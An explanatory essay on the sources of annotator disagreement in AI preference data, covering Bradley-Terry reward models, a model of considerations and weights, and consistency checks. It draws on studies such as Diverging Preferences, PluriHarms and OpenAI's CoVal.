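# Diagnosing Why People Disagree When They Label Data for AI Alignment

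## Three ways annotators can disagree about the same response

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. For language models, much of that effort relies on annotators, who are paid to compare responses written by a model. Developers then train the model to write more of what the annotators preferred. But annotators often disagree. *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites figures from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues on two public collections of such judgements, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. More than 30% of the examples contain disagreement, and annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Most of the disagreement therefore has other causes, which can't be identified from the votes alone.

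### From votes to a reward model

The annotation task in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, is typical. Participants saw a query with two responses side by side and compared them on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". They could add a note to explain their choice. The instructions asked for an overall preference and did not present more personalisation as a good thing. This sensibly avoids steering participants towards an answer, but it also leaves each of them to decide what makes one response better than another.

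The result is an overall verdict on which response is better. Preference data is a collection of these verdicts. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an entry usually holds a prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, though some datasets also hold rankings, numerical ratings or written critiques. MultiPref is unusually rich, with 10,461 pairs of responses from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few collections keep each annotator's own labels. Xu and colleagues complain that datasets more often have one annotator per item or combine several votes into a single label.

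Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every response a score. The standard link between scores and votes is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of response $A$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters, so a score has no meaning by itself. The wider the gap, the more reliably people choose the higher-scoring response. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded votes as probable as possible, which the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on score differences. The developers then train the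 language model to produce higher-scoring responses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

If eight out of ten annotators prefer $A$, the score gap that best fits their votes under the Bradley-Terry formula is the logarithm of 8/2, about 1.4. If the panel splits five to five, the best gap is zero, and the reward model treats the responses as equally good, even though perhaps no one on the panel does. Bradley-Terry assumes that a single score function underlies everyone's choices, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists differences between annotators among the ways real choices violate this assumption. It also cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the mix of annotator types, which requires rankings of three or more responses.

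In 2026, human votes are one of several inputs to training. OpenAI first published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, partly as guidelines for the people who label data for RLHF, according to RTInsights' *OpenAI’s New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*. The company now uses the Spec as a target for both training and evaluation, and says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that no single method teaches everything in it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, post-training aims at the values in a written constitution, and crowd workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Language models also act as judges and do part of the comparing. These methods don't eliminate disagreement, because somebody must still decide which considerations a written document should favour when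 they conflict. OpenAI acknowledges that a more intelligent model would not settle the matter, since intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make among values.

### Counting, perceiving and weighing

To ask why two annotators disagree, one needs some picture of how an annotator arrives at a verdict. The picture used from here on has three parts. A consideration is a feature of a response that someone counts for or against it, such as accuracy or caution. Perception is how strongly the annotator thinks the consideration is present. The trade-off weight is how much the consideration moves the verdict relative to the others. For annotator $j$, who compares responses $A$ and $B$:

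$$V_j = \sum_{k \in C_j} w_{jk}\, d_{jk} + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $C_j$ is the set of considerations that annotator $j$ counts, $d_{jk}$ is the level of consideration $k$ that $j$ perceives in $A$ minus the level that $j$ perceives in $B$, and $w_{jk}$ is the weight $j$ gives to $k$, which is negative for something bad. The term $\varepsilon_j$ is noise, such as a slip of the mouse, fatigue or a passing mood. The annotator chooses $A$ when $V_j$ is positive.

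If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the probability of choosing $A$ is $\sigma$ of the weighted sum. This is the Bradley-Terry model with each annotator's own weighted sum in place of the shared score gap. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation and nearly the same formula for AI judges. The lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised and his student Kenneth Hammond later applied to the study of judgement, breaks down human verdicts in a similar way.

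Surveys of annotator disagreement usually sort it differently. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) divides the sources into data factors such as ambiguous text, task factors such as unclear guidelines or interface design, and annotator factors such as values, group identity and error. These categories describe where a disagreement originates, whereas the weighted sum shows the step of the judgement at which it enters. Origins and steps do not correspond one to one. Vague guidelines, for example, may lead one annotator to leave a consideration out and another to overrate it. Knowing the step is more useful for deciding what to do about a split vote, because the step determines what would change the annotator's mind.

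### A five-to-five split over dosing advice

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is safe to take with another medicine. Response $A$ gives a dose and a warning. Response $B$ only tells the user to ask a doctor. Ten annotators compare the two and split evenly.

Suppose annotators compare the responses on usefulness, respect for the user's autonomy, and danger. The five who choose $A$, the dosing advice, all see it as 2 points more useful than $B$, 4 points more respectful of autonomy, and 4 points more dangerous. They weigh all three equally, with danger counting against a response, so $A$ comes out ahead by 2 + 4 − 4 = 2 points. The five who choose $B$ could have reached their decision in any of three ways.

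| What sets the two groups apart | Five who choose the dosing advice | Five who choose the referral |
|---|---|---|
| Counting: half never count autonomy | 2 + 4 − 4 = +2 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Perception: half see twice the danger | 2 + 4 − 4 = +2 | 2 + 4 − 8 = −2 |
| Weight: half give danger double weight | 2 + 4 − 4 = +2 | 2 + 4 − (2 × 4) = −2 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how little we can learn from the votes, since the split and the totals are the same in every row. A finer scale would not help, because someone who answers "B much better" rather than "B slightly better" is reporting the size of the total, which is −2 each time. With logistic noise, each annotator sides with their own group about 88% of the time, so all ten have fairly firm views. The reward model, trained on five votes each way, gives the two responses equal scores.

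Annotators can also split evenly when there is no difference between them. If all ten found the responses equally good and picked at random, they would split five to five about a quarter of the time. Anyone looking for deeper causes has to rule out chance first.

Verdicts on many pairs give information about why annotators disagree that a verdict on one pair lacks, at least when the pairs vary in what is at stake. Suppose the same ten annotators compare two answers about exercising with a sore back, where the fuller answer is 5 points more useful and 3 points more dangerous, and the user's autonomy is not at issue. Annotators who differ only in whether they count autonomy now agree, since everyone's sum is 5 − 3 = +2. Annotators who differ in the weight they give to danger divide again, because half of them count it double and get 5 − 6 = −1. If they differ in how much danger they perceive,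 the outcome depends on whether the five who were alarmed about the medicine are also alarmed about the exercises, and they may not be if their alarm came from knowing more about painkillers.

### Reasons and weights in theory

*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) presents a theory that can be used to distinguish failing to count a consideration from giving it a weight of zero. In this theory, a person's preferences depend on a set of motivating reasons and a weighing relation. Motivating reasons are propositions, true of some alternatives and false of others, that can affect the person's preferences. The weighing relation ranks combinations of reasons. The person prefers $x$ to $y$ exactly when the weighing relation ranks the motivating reasons true of $x$ above those true of $y$.

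They prove that a single weighing relation can represent a person's preferences however their motivating reasons change, if two conditions hold. First, the person must be indifferent between two alternatives if the same motivating reasons are true of both. Second, when a new reason begins to motivate the person but is true of neither alternative, their preference between the two must not change.

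Their illustration has two reasons, "health care is available to everyone" and "health care is cheap for me", which can carry weights of 2 and 1. Three hypothetical voters must choose between a policy that is universal but expensive for them and one that is cheap for them but not universal. Ada is motivated by both reasons and prefers the universal policy, 2 to 1. Ben has the same weighing relation, but only the cost to himself motivates him, so he prefers the cheap policy, 1 to 0. Cleo is motivated by both reasons but weighs them the other way round, so she also prefers the cheap policy. Ben and Cleo vote alike, but if universal access began to matter to Ben, he would switch to the universal policy, whereas Cleo already takes it into account and would not switch.

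Similarly, an annotator who never counted autonomy in the dosing question may still have a weight for it that they haven't applied. If that weight is the same as everyone else's, reminding them of autonomy adds 4 points to their sum, changing it from −2 to +2. The same reminder doesn't change the sum for an annotator who already counted autonomy and gives danger double weight.

Dietrich and List sketch several accounts of why a reason might fail to motivate someone, without choosing between them. The person may not distinguish the alternatives in that respect at all, may grasp the distinction only in the abstract, or may have their attention elsewhere. On any of these accounts, the theory lets us trace a disagreement to different motivating reasons, different weighing relations, or both. People can argue about which reasons ought to count, and agreeing on that may end the dispute. The theory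 leaves open whether argument can also change the weighing relation.

The weighted sum fits the theory imperfectly in three ways. First, the theory does not treat perception as a separate source of disagreement. A reason is either true of an alternative or not, and disputes about the facts are part of the ordinary exchange of information. Second, adding up weights is only a special case. In general, the force of one reason may depend on which others are present. In the dosing example, a warning improves dangerous advice but only clutters harmless advice. Third, the set of reasons may change from one choice to the next. Dietrich and List describe a car buyer who considers only the features that differ between the two cars being compared, and so prefers a sporty Beetle to a family hybrid, the hybrid to a Hummer, and the Hummer to the Beetle. No single set of scores can reproduce this cycle.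 The weighted sum is a simplification that makes measurement possible, but it will not fit an annotator who behaves like this buyer.

### Why the distinction blurs in data

In theory, Ben differs from Cleo in what would happen if his reasons changed, but a dataset of verdicts records only what did happen. In the weighted sum, leaving a consideration out of $C_j$ removes the same term as giving it a weight of zero, so the two produce identical verdicts on every pair. More generally, Dietrich and List (2016) show in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* that whenever their framework can explain a pattern of choices, it can also do so by supposing that the person attends to every property in every situation and by attributing all the variation to preferences between bundles of properties. They find this explanation psychologically implausible in many cases, but the choices alone do not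 refute it.

In practice, a small weight is hard to tell from a weight of zero. Transport economists have faced this problem in surveys where travellers choose between hypothetical trips. Their usual method gave each attribute of a trip two possible weights, one fixed at zero and one estimated from the choices, and they treated the share of people given zero as the share who ignored the attribute. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) tested this method in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, using 368 British rail and bus commuters who each made ten choices among three trips. The method implied that 44% of the commuters ignored the fare, which is hard to believe of people who pay it every working day.

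When the researchers estimated both weights freely, the model fitted much better, and the lower weight on fare was small but clearly different from zero. When they then kept one group's weights at zero and let everyone else's vary continuously, the share who ignored the fare fell from 44% to zero. But about half the sample still seemed to ignore the average length of delays, and 60% seemed to ignore a text-message service for delay information. In a second survey, of 996 rail commuters, the share who ignored the fare fell from 39% to 16% and stayed there.

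The opposite confusion is also possible. Hess and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't allow for people who ignore an attribute will understate how much it matters to everyone else. Later work supports the general warning. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) notes that more flexible studies traced many of the high rates of ignoring attributes to restrictive models. Its own analysis found that people ignored only one attribute, waiting time, at a rate of roughly 23%, and it acknowledges that even this figure might result from a restriction on the sign of the weights.

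Commuters in a survey read the fare and the journey time off the page, so they all start from the same quantities. Annotation is harder in this respect, because annotators have to judge for themselves how dangerous a paragraph of medical advice is. An annotator's verdict depends only on the product of the danger they perceive and the weight they give it, so eight points of danger at a weight of 1 have exactly the same effect as four points at a weight of 2.

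More verdicts of the same kind will not always break such ties, so other evidence may be needed. Dietrich and List recommend verbal reports, among other sources, and suggest that people may be better able to tell which properties they care about in a given choice than what in the situation made them care.

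## Ruling out error, unstable answers and unclear instructions

Before asking why two annotators disagree, it is worth finding out whether each of them would give the same answer twice. In a table of votes, inconsistency looks exactly like real disagreement. Suppose two annotators share the same preference on every item, each reports it correctly 85% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them slips:

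$$2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.255$$

They disagree on 25.5% of items although nothing divides them. Anyone who went on to compare their values would be explaining slips.

The same arithmetic offers a way out. If one of these annotators judged every item twice, the two sets of answers would also differ on 25.5% of items. How often annotators contradict themselves is therefore a baseline for how often they should contradict each other, and only the excess needs explaining. If the two really hold opposite preferences on a share $s$ of items, they disagree on a share

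$$D = 0.255\,(1-s) + 0.745\,s$$

of all items, so a disagreement rate of 35% would mean that they truly differ on about 19% of them. This is only a rough correction. Slips are more common on close calls, and two annotators may slip in the same direction if both tend to favour whichever response comes first. Different checks catch different faults.

### Five checks on an annotator's answers

The cheapest check is to repeat some items within a session. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recommends repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and at least 15–20 repeats per person. The paper estimates that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 task. Twenty repeats will identify someone who answers at random, but not much more, since an annotator whose true consistency is 75% could easily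 score from 55% to 95%. A changed answer may also mean that the two responses were equally good, so the repeats should include some pairs in which one response is clearly better.

Someone who always picks the response on the left will pass this check, because the same response is on the left both times. Showing the pair again in reverse order exposes the habit. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an AI model picked the same winner 98.6% of the time when researchers repeated 493 comparisons exactly, but about 9% of its answers flipped when they swapped the order.

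If random error is the only problem and an annotator reports a stable preference correctly with probability $p$ in either order, reversing the order changes the answer with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than 50%. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a panel of AI judges named a different winner in 55.4% of reversed pairs, so position must have influenced them. When the rate is below 50%, reversal alone can't separate random error from a mild position habit. Comparing reversed pairs with pairs repeated in the same order can, because only a position habit makes answers change more often in the reversed pairs.

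Annotators may also remember their earlier answers, so a stricter test repeats the questions after a few days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally found one response much better and 58.6% where they had found it slightly better. By the arithmetic above, people report strong preferences correctly about 85% of the time and slight ones about 71% of the time. Two people with identical tastes would then disagree on 41% of the slight preferences. Ten people are too few for precise figures, and some may have changed their minds, but the researchers had good reason to test their model only on strong preferences.

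Passing a delayed and reversed retest is good evidence that an annotator's answers are stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were, then rated some pairs again much later in the opposite order. Each annotator's ratings hardly changed. Yet agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because each annotator was consistent, the differences between them were probably real. If their ratings had changed on the retest, it would have been unclear whether the delay or the order was the cause.

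Attention checks are items with a correct answer that nobody who reads them could dispute. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI and included three items that told them to give a rating within a certain range. They excluded the eight people out of 108 who failed any of these checks. *Play Favorites* (2025) altered responses so that they deserved low scores on particular qualities, removed annotators who repeatedly missed this, and had others redo their work. Failing a check suggests that someone isn't reading, but passing shows only that they were reading at that moment, not that they had an opinion about every other item. If the correct answer to a check is debatable, the check will screen out people who hold a different opinion as well as people who are careless.

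The last check is to have the same items labeled under different instructions. Rewording alone often changes the results, though it shouldn't. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrased guidelines lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72 on kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, even though the annotators confirmed that the task was the same. The paper's own test with ten annotators found a drop of 0.07. If answers change only when the new instructions add substance, the original question probably left out something that annotators were filling in differently.

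### From non-attitudes to genuine preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues use such checks to examine whether the annotator had a preference to report at all. They place answers on a spectrum. Non-attitudes, at one end, are answers from people who have no opinion but reply because someone asked. The idea goes back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Constructed preferences come next. People form them on the spot from whatever stands out. They partly reflect what the person cares about, but a different wording might have produced a different answer. Genuine preferences, at the far end, hold up over time and across wordings and fit with the person's related attitudes. The researchers also allow for measurement artifacts, such as a high score for a response the annotator misread.

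Answers that change when a question is repeated suggest non-attitudes, and answers that change with the wording suggest constructed preferences. Answers that change with the order of presentation suggest careless answering. Conflicting answers to different items about the same value suggest that the annotator has no coherent view or is still forming one.

They tried the diagnostics on two existing datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of AI responses in conversation. They looked for pairs of similar items that one annotator had scored at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and found them in 20% of 683 candidate pairs from PRISM and 36% of 673 from PluriHarms. Of the 136 pairs flagged as inconsistent in PRISM, only 65 had identical responses, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. The other 71 pairs had different responses, so scoring them differently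 was not inconsistent.

The researchers classified the 44 exact repeats by hand. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 to be constructed preferences, four to be measurement artifacts and one to be a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another was shown a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model and scored it 87, then 54. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive.

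The proportions are less informative than the examples. The researchers classified cases partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so their finding that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes largely follows from the method. They also examined only inconsistent answers, so they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general.

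PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar requests instead. Three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings on these differed by more than 30 points. One annotator, who had passed all three attention checks, gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, the researchers judged one request to be more harmful, but 7.9% of the paired ratings rated the other as more harmful by over 15 points. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent and which were worse, so some of these apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

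### Does filtering remove noise or opinions?

The most consequential result concerns what happens when inconsistent annotators are left out. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator $a$ and theme $t$, they calculated

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{expected variance of as many of } a\text{'s ratings picked at random}}$$

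A ratio well below 1 means the annotator rates requests on the same theme alike, while a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to their ratings. Annotators below the median ratio gave harm ratings that were on average 13.2 points higher than those above it. The researchers then simulated five-person panels, with ratings split at 50 into harmful and not harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

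The appendix gives somewhat different numbers. Verdicts on 17 of the dataset's 150 requests (11.3%) flipped when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 flipped when they came only from the less consistent half. Together the two counts make 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from. The filter also removes half the annotators, and removing half at random would flip some close verdicts too. The researchers don't report how many verdicts random removal would flip.

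More seriously, the ratio compares ratings of different requests on one theme, while a retest compares ratings of the same request. PluriHarms deliberately includes requests that range from harmless to dangerous. Suppose five concern privacy, with two asking how data protection works and three asking how to spy on a neighbour. Someone who rates all five at 80 has no variance and counts as perfectly consistent. Someone who rates the first two at 10 and the others at 90 has high variance, even if they would give the same ratings next month. The filter therefore tends to favour people who judge by topic over people who judge by detail. This may partly explain why the "inconsistent" annotators look more permissive, since they give low harm ratings to the milder requests on an alarming topic.

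Demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio, so the filter probably doesn't exclude any recognisable group, but it can exclude a point of view. The ratio correlates at −0.65 with an annotator's average harm rating, so filtering moves the panel towards stricter people. Some of the differences in strictness reflect people's lives and values. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm ratings and more educated people gave lower ones, although traits by themselves explained only about 2% of the variation.

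Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that some apparent non-attitudes may reflect unusual values, and that whether filtering improves a reward model is still an open question. Their evidence shows that the choice of annotators can change the verdict, but not that the filtered verdict is better. A real retest, in which annotators whom the filter would remove judge the same items again, would help to decide whom to keep. Those who repeat their unusual answers should stay, although a few of them may be misreading a criterion the same way each time, which a retest would not detect.

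### What divided annotators disagree about

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the items themselves for causes of disagreement. They used MultiPref, which has four verdicts on each pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators score each response separately from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them were neutral or had only slight preferences. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divided. From a sample of 100 divided pairs in each dataset, they identified ten causes of disagreement and grouped them into four classes.

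| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
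| Refusals | One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over one pair can have several causes. Length is the most common cause in both datasets, and moral disagreement is less common than one might expect from debates about whose values AI should follow.

The last row covers disagreements over the AI's mistakes, such as invented facts, which some annotators missed or minded less than others. It appears to be the source of the claim, cited earlier, that error accounts for fewer than a quarter of disagreements, but it doesn't measure how often annotators make mistakes. Nobody in the study judged a pair twice, so there is no way to tell from it how many of the disagreements over length would survive a retest. An annotator who likes long answers today and short ones tomorrow can produce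 the same disagreement as two people with stable, opposite tastes. Identifying the causes also takes interpretation. When three of the researchers labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa just under 0.6.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models detect pairs that divide annotators. Ideally, a model would give the two responses in such a pair similar scores. For a model trained on the combined HelpSteer2 scores, the average gap was 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where most called it a tie. Where annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie. In the dosing example, a five-to-five split produced equal scores because the model was fitted to those votes. A new pair has no votes to fit, so the model favours the kind of response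 that usually won in training.

The researchers also used the score gap to distinguish pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Guessing would score 0.5 on this test. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's vote instead of the majority's. Models that predict a spread of scores did better, reaching 0.65 at best.

AI judges were just as decisive when annotators disagreed. On MultiPref, a judge named a winner in 73.1% of the pairs on which annotators agreed and 76.0% of the pairs on which they were strongly divided. When annotators were divided over whether to comply or refuse, the judge chose the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A model designed to refuse whenever some users would object would therefore score badly, whatever the merits of that policy. These tests used models that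 are now old, so the exact figures may have changed. Developers need to identify divided items before training, because a confident score doesn't mean that people agreed.

### Items, annotators or the form of the question

If some items were inherently divisive, people would disagree about them however the question was asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, using 720 items from a dataset published by Anthropic. Each item had a conversation and two possible responses. Thirty-three graduate students judged the items, with two students assigned to each. They judged the same items in two formats at different times. In one format they rated each response from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose the better response and said how much better it was.

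Neither format produced clearly better agreement. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices, which is some evidence against the common belief that comparisons are more reliable. But annotators disagreed on different items in the two formats. The researchers called an item ambiguous if the two annotators were at least three points apart. The overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. They conclude that disagreement depends more on task design than on the items.

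Inconsistent answers from individual students could also explain the low overlap. When the researchers compared each student's choices with the preferences implied by the same student's ratings, the two matched exactly in only 60% of cases. Different students choosing between the same two responses matched each other in 59%. Students agreed with themselves across formats about as often as they agreed with one another. No student repeated a task in the same format, so some of the mismatch between formats could be ordinary inconsistency, which would also make disagreement fall on different items each time. The items do matter somewhat, since two unrelated sets of these sizes would overlap by only about 0.11. The study does establish that a single split vote between two people is weak evidence that an item is divisive.

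The choice of annotators also mattered. Dsouza and Kovatchev had pairs of small language models judge the items as well. The items that divided the models had an overlap of less than 0.07 with those that divided the students, so disagreement between small models is a poor guide to where people will disagree.

### Asking for one reading or for many

Some disagreement comes from instructions that leave people to guess what the question is. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately kept their instructions vague, so the students who rated "quality" decided for themselves what it meant. How much to tighten such instructions depends on what the data is for. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one view set out in the guidelines, from descriptive annotation, in which people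 give their own views.

Three groups of 20 annotators labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.20. The second group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech in a detailed set of guidelines, and their agreement was 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition of hate speech, and their agreement was 0.15, no better than the first group's.

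The second group answered a different question, so its agreement does not show that the first group was confused and the guidelines cleared things up. People can apply a rule they disagree with, and their agreement then shows that the rule is clear, not that they share the view behind it. A test of whether unclear instructions caused a disagreement should clarify the question without supplying the answer.

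With prescriptive instructions, a split vote is a problem to fix, because either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines didn't cover the case. With descriptive instructions, it may be an error or a real difference in views. Measures of agreement can't distinguish the two, so repeats and retests matter more for descriptive data. Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate but warn against leaving the choice open, since the resulting data neither records people's views nor reflects one view consistently.

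Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, suggest deciding how to treat disagreement based on the type of task. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. But identifying sexist or political language draws on people's experiences and beliefs, so some disagreement is worth keeping. They recommend running a small pilot study, then checking whether each disagreement came from the task design, an ambiguous guideline or personal judgement.

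They also describe how pursuing agreement can go wrong. Researchers at UCLA classified television programmes by type of violence, using rules designed to make coders agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action crime series, which few viewers would accept.

In the dosing example, a prescriptive instruction might say that the assistant should give standard doses of common medicines with a warning. All ten annotators could then choose the dosing advice, and a developer who had already settled on that policy would have the training data it needed. But the five who worried about danger would still be worried, and their votes would no longer show it. Someone who wants to know why the annotators disagree should specify only what everyone needs to answer the same question, such as who the user is and whether to judge the response for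 that user or for the public. The annotators should decide how much danger is too much.

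## Finding out which considerations each annotator counts

Once annotators have shown that their answers are stable, the next step is to find out which considerations they based them on. The easy way is to have them mark which considerations mattered on a list, such as accuracy, length and safety, but then they can report only the considerations on the list. In the dosing example, a form that listed only usefulness and danger would leave out the user's autonomy. The five annotators who chose the dosing advice partly out of respect for that autonomy would look as if they cared little about danger.

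Having a language model write the list doesn't solve the problem. In *RubricBench* (2026), people compared pairs of responses using written criteria. Their verdicts matched the benchmark's answers 92.0% of the time when people had written the criteria, but 61.0% of the time when a Gemini model had. One list written by a model put literal obedience to the prompt ahead of safety, so it favoured a response that broke the safety policy.

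### Asking for reasons before showing a list

It is safer to ask for a verdict first, then for reasons in the annotator's own words, and to show a list only after that. Annotators should have actual responses in front of them, because people often discover what they care about by judging cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) describes earlier systems that relied on this, including one in which experts refined their evaluation criteria as they graded a model's outputs and another in which annotators could revise a concept as they saw new cases. The reasons someone gives on the first few items may therefore be incomplete, so it is worth asking again later in the session.

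Comments on particular passages are another source of evidence about which considerations an annotator counts. The method in *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns a reusable list of criteria from experts' margin comments on a text. If the list captures what an expert counts, it should help predict the expert's other comments, so the paper tests it that way. On average, the method predicted comments better than the alternatives, which included reusing the most similar old comment.

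Annotators can reveal more of their reasons in a conversation than in a comment box. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model guides people through dialogues in which they criticise an AI agent's behaviour and construct their preferences. These preferences may be better considered than a quick verdict. But a consideration that first occurs to someone during the dialogue can't explain a verdict they gave earlier, so anyone diagnosing an existing disagreement should record each person's verdict and first reasons before the dialogue starts.

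### What an annotator's silence means

Open-ended reasons show only what each annotator happened to mention. Suppose three of the ten annotators in the dosing example write that users have a right to decide for themselves, and the other seven don't mention it. Some of the seven may have thought of autonomy and rejected it as irrelevant, others may have overlooked it, and a few may have counted it but found it too obvious to write down or grown tired of typing. A reminder could change the verdicts of those who overlooked it, but it gives the others nothing new to consider.

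Annotators may overlook a consideration, because what they notice depends on what they can see. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators judged whether each of two responses from an AI agent leaked private information or omitted something relevant. They saw the two responses but not the records the agent had worked from, and they noticed omissions mostly when the other response contained the missing information. If both responses omit the same information, an annotator may therefore not mention it, even if it would have mattered a lot to them.

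To find out whether an annotator rejected a consideration or overlooked it, a researcher can collect every consideration anyone raised, merge the duplicates, and show the list to all the annotators. Each annotator then rates every consideration on a scale from negative through zero to positive. An annotator who never mentioned autonomy has rejected it if they now rate it at zero, but if they rate it at 7, they either overlooked it or left it unsaid. Asking them to judge the original pair again can help tell which, since a changed verdict would suggest an oversight.

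Merging and rewording other people's reasons can distort them. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on the design of public space, the researcher consolidated participants' descriptions over several rounds and had participants check the result. Unclear wording is a particular risk. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), annotators from outside the community applied criteria based on community workshops. They traced many of their disagreements to unclear language, and they also differed on subjective questions, such as whether the pattern on a guide cane was "too decorative". A rating of zero may therefore mean that an annotator didn't understand the criterion, and an example from the person who wrote it would help.

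The opposite risk is that people endorse whatever they see. For *Value Kaleidoscope* (2023), three annotators marked whether each of 698 values, rights and duties was relevant to the situation it came with. Any two annotators gave the same mark 90.3% of the time, but agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.073. This happens when nearly every item gets the same mark, presumably "relevant" here. The items may well have been relevant, but we can't tell from such uniform marks which considerations each annotator counts. Adding a few considerations that plainly don't apply would show how readily each annotator marks things as relevant.

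### How OpenAI collected criteria from a thousand people

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, used part of this procedure with about 1,000 participants from 19 countries. It reused the prompts from OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey that led the company to change its Model Spec. The prompts are synthetic and pose deliberately contentious questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. A language model had written the responses to reflect different views of the ideal answer.

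Each participant saw up to 20 prompts. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and then rated six prepared criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating means a response should do what the criterion describes, a negative rating means it should avoid doing so, and a rating further from zero means the participant cares more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria. Because the ranking came first, a prompt's prepared criteria could not influence how people ranked its responses, but they may have influenced the criteria people wrote themselves.

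The researchers then used language models to remove written-in criteria that ignored the instructions (such as "+1"), contradicted themselves, were unclear, or had little to do with the prompt. This left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Some cleaning was unavoidable, but removing a criterion as irrelevant overrules a participant who thought it relevant, and a study of considerations is meant to record what participants think is relevant. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that these decisions may reflect the models' quirks.

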